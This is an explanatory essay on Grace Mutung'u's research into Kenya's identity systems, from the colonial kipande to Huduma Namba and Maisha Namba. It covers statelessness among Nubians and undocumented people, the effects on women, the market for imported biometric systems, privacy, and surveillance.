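Kenya's first identity document was the kipande, which the British introduced around the time of the First World War. Mutung'u and Rutenberg describe it as a card that African men wore around the neck on a string, and say its main purpose was to control their labour and movement. An opinion piece in The Standard that favours digital ID, *Why digital identity is imperative for Kenya’s digital transformation*, also describes the kipande as a tool of exploitation and adds that it helped officials collect hut tax.

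Officials recorded each man's clan and tribe. The British had settled Nubians, whose ancestors came from what is now South Sudan, in the Kibera area of Nairobi. They did not recognise Nubians as a Kenyan tribe, so the register had no code for them. Later governments used the missing code to refuse them identity cards. The 2009 census finally listed Nubians as a tribe, and in 2011 an African Union committee on children's rights told Kenya to take special measures to register Nubian children. In 2020 Nubians still had to go before security committees, which could ask for their grandparents' identity cards.

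Parents need a national ID card to register a birth, and since 2016 children have needed a birth certificate to go to school. Mutung'u told Women in Identity that people who lost their ID cards were risking their children's chances of ever getting one.

Huduma Namba required these same documents for enrolment. Mutung'u and Rutenberg conclude that making a main identity document depend on another will entrench statelessness, in which no state recognises a person as its citizen. The regulations of October 2020 let officials accept or reject an applicant's papers, but neither set of rules gave people without papers another way to enrol. The executive issued the regulations without parliamentary debate and seemed to have dropped a 2019 bill that would have required it.

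The article is a seven-page legal commentary. It draws on statutes, the judgment, human rights reports, news stories and tweets from the hearing, so it is more reliable on the law than on people's motives. The authors base their claim that many Kenyans enrolled for fear of losing services on what they call "cursory interviews", and cite a news story as the source. They also report that Nubians, Kenyan Arabs and people from border communities were among those who enrolled, and that many brought their children, hoping to spare them the same trouble. The document requirement therefore excluded only those members of these communities who had no papers.

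It is also unclear how much worse a digital system would make their position. People without a card already struggled to find work or buy a SIM card. The government had announced that Huduma Namba would become the only way to get services, which would have left them much worse off, but the court made enrolment voluntary while it heard the case. The 2020 article's prediction was reasonable, but the scheme did not run long enough to test it.

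Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions. In *Statelessness and Digital Identity*, Manby (2025) looks for a better measure than "inclusion" of whether an identification system is acceptable. According to Biometric Update's *Build digital ID systems that address underlying causes of statelessness*, she argues that a digital system may reproduce or intensify exclusion if it ignores the legal and institutional causes of statelessness. Mutung'u cites an earlier article by Manby, so their work is not entirely separate.

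Balaton-Chrimes (2026) recounts in *The Conundrum of Ethnic Recognition and the Limits of Group-Based Citizenship Campaigning* how three smaller groups, the Makonde, Shona and Pemba, moved from statelessness or undocumented nationality to recognised citizenship through campaigns for their groups. Their experience offers more direct support for Mutung'u's view that citizenship disputes need a political solution before a technical one. But Balaton-Chrimes warns that such campaigns reinforce the idea that people belong to Kenya through an ethnic group, and that digitisation makes this risk harder to manage. The Nubians' experience after 2009 also suggests that listing a group as a tribe does not guarantee its members equal treatment.

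### What the enrolment figures leave out

Mutung'u's second study was part of a ten-country project that Research ICT Africa ran with the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. Researchers in each country applied a framework the centre had devised to evaluate India's Aadhaar. Biometric Update's *Major research project examines digital identity in 10 African countries* lists the framework's three tests: a system's legal basis, its effect on rights and its risks. The tests allowed comparisons between countries, but none measures how much time or money a scheme might save.

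In *Digital Identity in Kenya*, Mutung'u (2021) found that the law put introducing technology ahead of fixing long-standing faults in registration. The Registration of Persons Act did not fit with other citizenship laws, and the registration bureau, which had discretion over who got an identity card, was part of the ministry responsible for internal security. Not having a card was an offence, which gave the police an opportunity to harass people.

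She was also concerned about police clearance certificates, which Kenyans call certificates of "good conduct" and which many employers require. To issue one, the police check the applicant's fingerprints against a criminal database. Mutung'u argued that this practice had made police access to the national identification database seem normal, and that such access would matter more once the database was digital.

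In a blog post for the same project, Mutung'u described meeting a young man travelling to Nyeri, about 200 km from Nairobi, for one of these certificates. He lived in Machakos county, much closer to the capital. He had applied online and praised the system, but he still had to give his fingerprints at a police office. The nearest office had no appointments for at least 45 days, while the one in Nyeri had one the next day.

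She used his journey to explain the difference between verifying a document and authenticating a person. An official can check a document without its owner present, but a fingerprint check requires the person to turn up. Digital ID that relies on biometrics may therefore save people less travel than the government promises.

If the state had already held the man's fingerprints in a central database, the police might have been able to use those and spare him the trip. But that convenience would require giving the police access to a database of everyone's fingerprints, which is the kind of access Mutung'u objects to.

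In her blog post, Mutung'u also questions the government's use of enrolment numbers to measure success. She gives the government's figure as about 36 million people by May 2019. In their article, she and Rutenberg give it as about 38 million, which they called extraordinary for a country of perhaps 45–50 million where children under six were exempt. Both figures are well above the 31 million that the interior ministry's Karanja Kibicho gave the High Court. Her argument does not depend on which figure is right, because people without papers may be a small share of the population and still come mostly from communities that are already marginalised.

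Many people who enrolled did not get their cards. After printing began in late 2020, the government texted more than 2.2 million people about their cards, and about 300,000 (roughly 14%) responded. Officials then began tracing people to their rural homes. In one county, 51,000 cards were uncollected. Officials suspected that many young people had missed the texts because they had changed their SIM cards after taking out mobile loans.

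Mutung'u treats this as evidence that people on low incomes experience identity systems differently. It plausibly explains some of the missing replies, but she gives no breakdown by income or age. Others may have distrusted the scheme or seen no use for a second card while the first still worked.

### Women and the companies behind digital ID

The law that introduced the kipande in 1915 required African males over 16 to register, so the system initially excluded women. In a 2022 *Business and Human Rights Journal* article on women and digital ID, Mutung'u argues that this exclusion still affects women. She adds that their contribution to newer uses of the system has gone unrecognised and that nobody has engaged with them about remedies. She thinks digital ID could continue and worsen these injustices because it builds on the existing system.

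In research she cites, single mothers complained that officials asked them for affidavits from their children's fathers when they applied for identity papers. She also cites the Kenya Human Rights Commission, which documented stateless women who could not get maternity care because they had no national ID.

Mutung'u analyses the problem using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states must protect people's rights, companies must respect them, and people whose rights are violated must have access to a remedy. She combines this framework with decolonial theory, which examines how ideas and institutions from colonial rule persist after independence. She aims to separate digital ID from its colonial legacy and limit the growing power of the companies involved. She also wants a view of human rights that accounts for how disadvantages linked to sex, ethnicity and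 other factors combine.

The framework suits digital ID because a person may lose a service through the combined actions of a ministry, a technology supplier and a phone company. Its weakness is enforcement, since the principles are not a treaty and do not by themselves give anyone a right to sue a company. Mutung'u seems to have had doubts about the wider human rights system too. She told OpenGlobalRights that even after the UN adopted the principles, she had not seen a holistic approach to human rights there, and that practitioners like her were still outsiders.

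In her Kenya chapter of *Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues, 2021), Mutung'u reports that mobile operators resisted systems that would have given officials access to subscriber data. Safaricom was among those who went to court against the system for detecting counterfeit phones, arguing that less invasive methods existed. This does not make Safaricom a reliable guardian of privacy, but a policy that only restrained companies could miss cases where they protect their customers from the government.

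### Her proposals and the case for digital ID

Mutung'u does not oppose digital ID in principle. She told Ubisecure that the court case was about issues like centralisation and surveillance, and that anyone could see the benefit of better services. She particularly liked e-government because it could bring services closer to people across a large country, provided the government addressed the cost of the paid intermediaries many Kenyans use.

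Her main proposal is to reverse the order of enrolment so that the government starts with people who have no papers. In her interview for Research ICT Africa, Mutung’u suggested that police refer people without an ID to the registration service instead of arresting them. Officials could count the children who lacked birth certificates and issue the documents at their schools, instead of keeping those children out, as was then the policy. These are modest changes, and the school proposal needs little new technology. It is harder to decide what to do when officials doubt that a child is Kenyan, and a visit to the school would not settle that question.

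The country study for Research ICT Africa also proposes changes to institutions. Mutung'u wanted the state to treat identity documents as a right and to create a governing structure dedicated to resolving citizenship and identification problems. She also wanted people to be able to see their own data and find out who else has access to it and why, and she wanted an independent body to oversee data sharing. Such oversight is especially important when many agencies use the same register, because the person concerned may never find out that two of them have exchanged data.

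She went further in the Ubisecure interview, suggesting that groups of citizens should be able to analyse the data that governments hold about them, much as they can use published statistics. This would help a community show that officials were registering its members more slowly than others. But it also creates a risk because, as she said in the interview, data about a group can affect its members even if it does not identify them. Campaigns had already used Kenya's published voter register to target people by ethnicity. She did not explain who would decide which groups could have the data or what they could do with it.

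Development agencies' case for digital ID starts with the estimated 500 million Africans who have no birth certificate or national ID, a figure given in Africa Portal's *Towards the Evaluation of Socio-digital ID Ecosystems in Africa*. According to the same paper, digital systems appeal to governments because they are relatively easy, cheap and convenient. Mutung'u told Research ICT Africa that humanitarian agencies use digital ID to manage services and stop people from collecting double rations. It also lets agencies share records when people move to another country, or send cash instead of food. Banks and lenders want digital ID to exchange credit information.

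A digital ID does not have to depend on earlier identity documents. The Red Cross tested digital ID in Kenya for giving cash to people who had no official identification. IFRC's *DIGID More Lessons Learnt from Kenya* (2022) describes the first pilots, which took place in April and May 2021 in Turkana in the north and in Mathare, a settlement in Nairobi. An aid agency can use such an ID because it only needs to know whom it is paying. Kenya's national ID is also proof of citizenship, so the state cannot adopt the same solution without deciding who is a citizen.

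Sharing aid records can cause harm when they are used as evidence against people's nationality. The system flagged more than 40,000 Kenyans as refugees after they received food and medical help at refugee camps as children. When they turned 18, the government refused to register them as citizens, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Digital ID*. Mutung'u cites the same problem of double registration in her 2022 article.

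For Kenya, the benefits of a new scheme are also smaller than the African total suggests, because most adults already have a card that banks and government offices accept. The financial-inclusion paper on Maisha Namba, whose drafts Mutung'u commented on, makes the same point. FinDev Gateway's *Citizen Experiences With DPI* (2024) presents digital ID as a way to meet documentation requirements and get affordable financial services. But businesses told the researchers that working digital authentication already existed. The researchers feared that Kenya had little to gain from a new system and risked significant harm, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID rollout holds trust, transparency lessons*. They found that people still registered for the new card with paper forms, passport photos and manual fingerprints.

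Mutung'u has also criticized how governments adopt these systems. She told OpenGlobalRights that they seemed to do so because the systems were available, without properly assessing what people needed, and that the decisions were made in forums closed to the public. She expected people to demand more accountability from the World Bank, which promotes many of Africa's technology reforms. She hoped that by 2030 people would be discussing data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes, and would be receiving reports on how others had used their data that year.

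### Imported technology, privacy and AI

Mutung'u has said little in public about AI. Her clearest remark is in the 2019 interview with Women in Identity, where she criticised the idea that Africans must leapfrog into a "fourth industrial revolution". She said people had almost given up thinking and wanted to believe that AI or better technology could solve everything. She said "I don't think technology will help us" unless the human problems are resolved first.

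Taken literally, this remark is too strong, as one of her own favourite examples shows. She told Ubisecure that mobile money had been revolutionary for people without bank accounts. Kenya had not resolved its citizenship disputes when the service began, but people without papers could benefit because users did not at first need a national ID. The government later tied the service to the ID. The remark is more convincing as a warning about technology that depends on an unfair registration system.

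Her worry about imported technology is partly economic. In the same podcast she said that most African countries got everything in digital ID from abroad, including the idea, the software and the algorithms that identify people. The only exception she knew of was Ghana, which printed its cards locally. She thought importing the technology would leave countries dependent on their suppliers, and that Africans would spend money on the systems without learning how to make them.

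The Atlantic Council's later report, *Biometrics and digital identity in Africa* (2025), supports her description of the market. It reports that 49 African countries have at least one kind of biometric system and that foreign companies dominate the supply. These companies, which include Idemia and Thales of France, Veridos of Germany and Huawei of China, provide hardware and algorithms. Governments often pay with loans from institutions such as the World Bank, which also influences how they buy and run the systems. Mutung'u had predicted that Kenyans would eventually develop a form of digital ID that foreign vendors did not expect, as they had once used phone airtime as money before mobile money existed, but the report shows little sign of this.

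Producing the systems locally would not necessarily make them fairer. Mutung'u pointed out that fingerprint readers in an earlier election had trouble reading the prints of people whose work wears down their fingertips, such as miners, coffee pickers and women who wash clothes or plait hair. A Kenyan company could make the same mistake if it tested its software only on office workers. In her 2022 article, she also cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis programs misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

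At an August 2020 online session held by the bloggers' association BAKE, Mutung'u argued that most Kenyans understand the idea of privacy but are hardly aware of how it applies online, according to Techweez's *BAKE Kenya and Data Protection*. The speakers also discussed a "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about their data but give it away for services. Lack of awareness may only partly explain why people gave up their data for Huduma Namba. Mutung'u and Rutenberg had found that privacy became secondary for people at risk of statelessness because the consequences of having no papers were so serious.

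She advised Ubisecure's listeners never to imagine that they had nothing to hide. She said digital ID also reveals information about "people who are like you", so one person's privacy is other people's privacy too. This is relevant to AI systems that sort people by shared characteristics, although she was speaking about data in general. She also warned in the interview that digital lending, which relies heavily on analysing people's phone data, had many unresolved problems.

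Biometric data carries a further risk because people can't reset a leaked fingerprint as they would a password. Mutung'u made this point in *Why Kenya’s digital ID roll-out must face up to data protection risks*, after the High Court stopped the Huduma card rollout in October 2021. She added that governments could use digital ID data to make unfair decisions about groups, intentionally or not, and that people should therefore help design the system.

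The same month, Roberts and colleagues published their review of surveillance law in six African countries. In their joint introduction, they explain that AI and automated searches make mass surveillance affordable because the state no longer needs several people to follow each target. In her own chapter, Mutung'u discusses Kenya's databases and writes that Huduma Namba could arguably become the country's most comprehensive surveillance system if the government combined it with private data such as phone numbers and social media.

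She returned to the subject in 2025 on a panel in Nairobi with Richard Ngamita, co-founder of the research group Thraets. *Surveillance, Power, and Participation* (Gathecha, 2025) uses the discussion to describe how African states now exercise control through AI systems and data-sharing as well as riot police. The description is Gathecha's and is weak evidence of Mutung'u's exact position.

Kenya has a national AI strategy for 2025–2030, began work on a policy for AI and emerging technology in November 2025, and now has an AI Bill, as CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya’s evolving AI governance ecosystem* explains. Mutung'u does not appear to have published a view on the bill.
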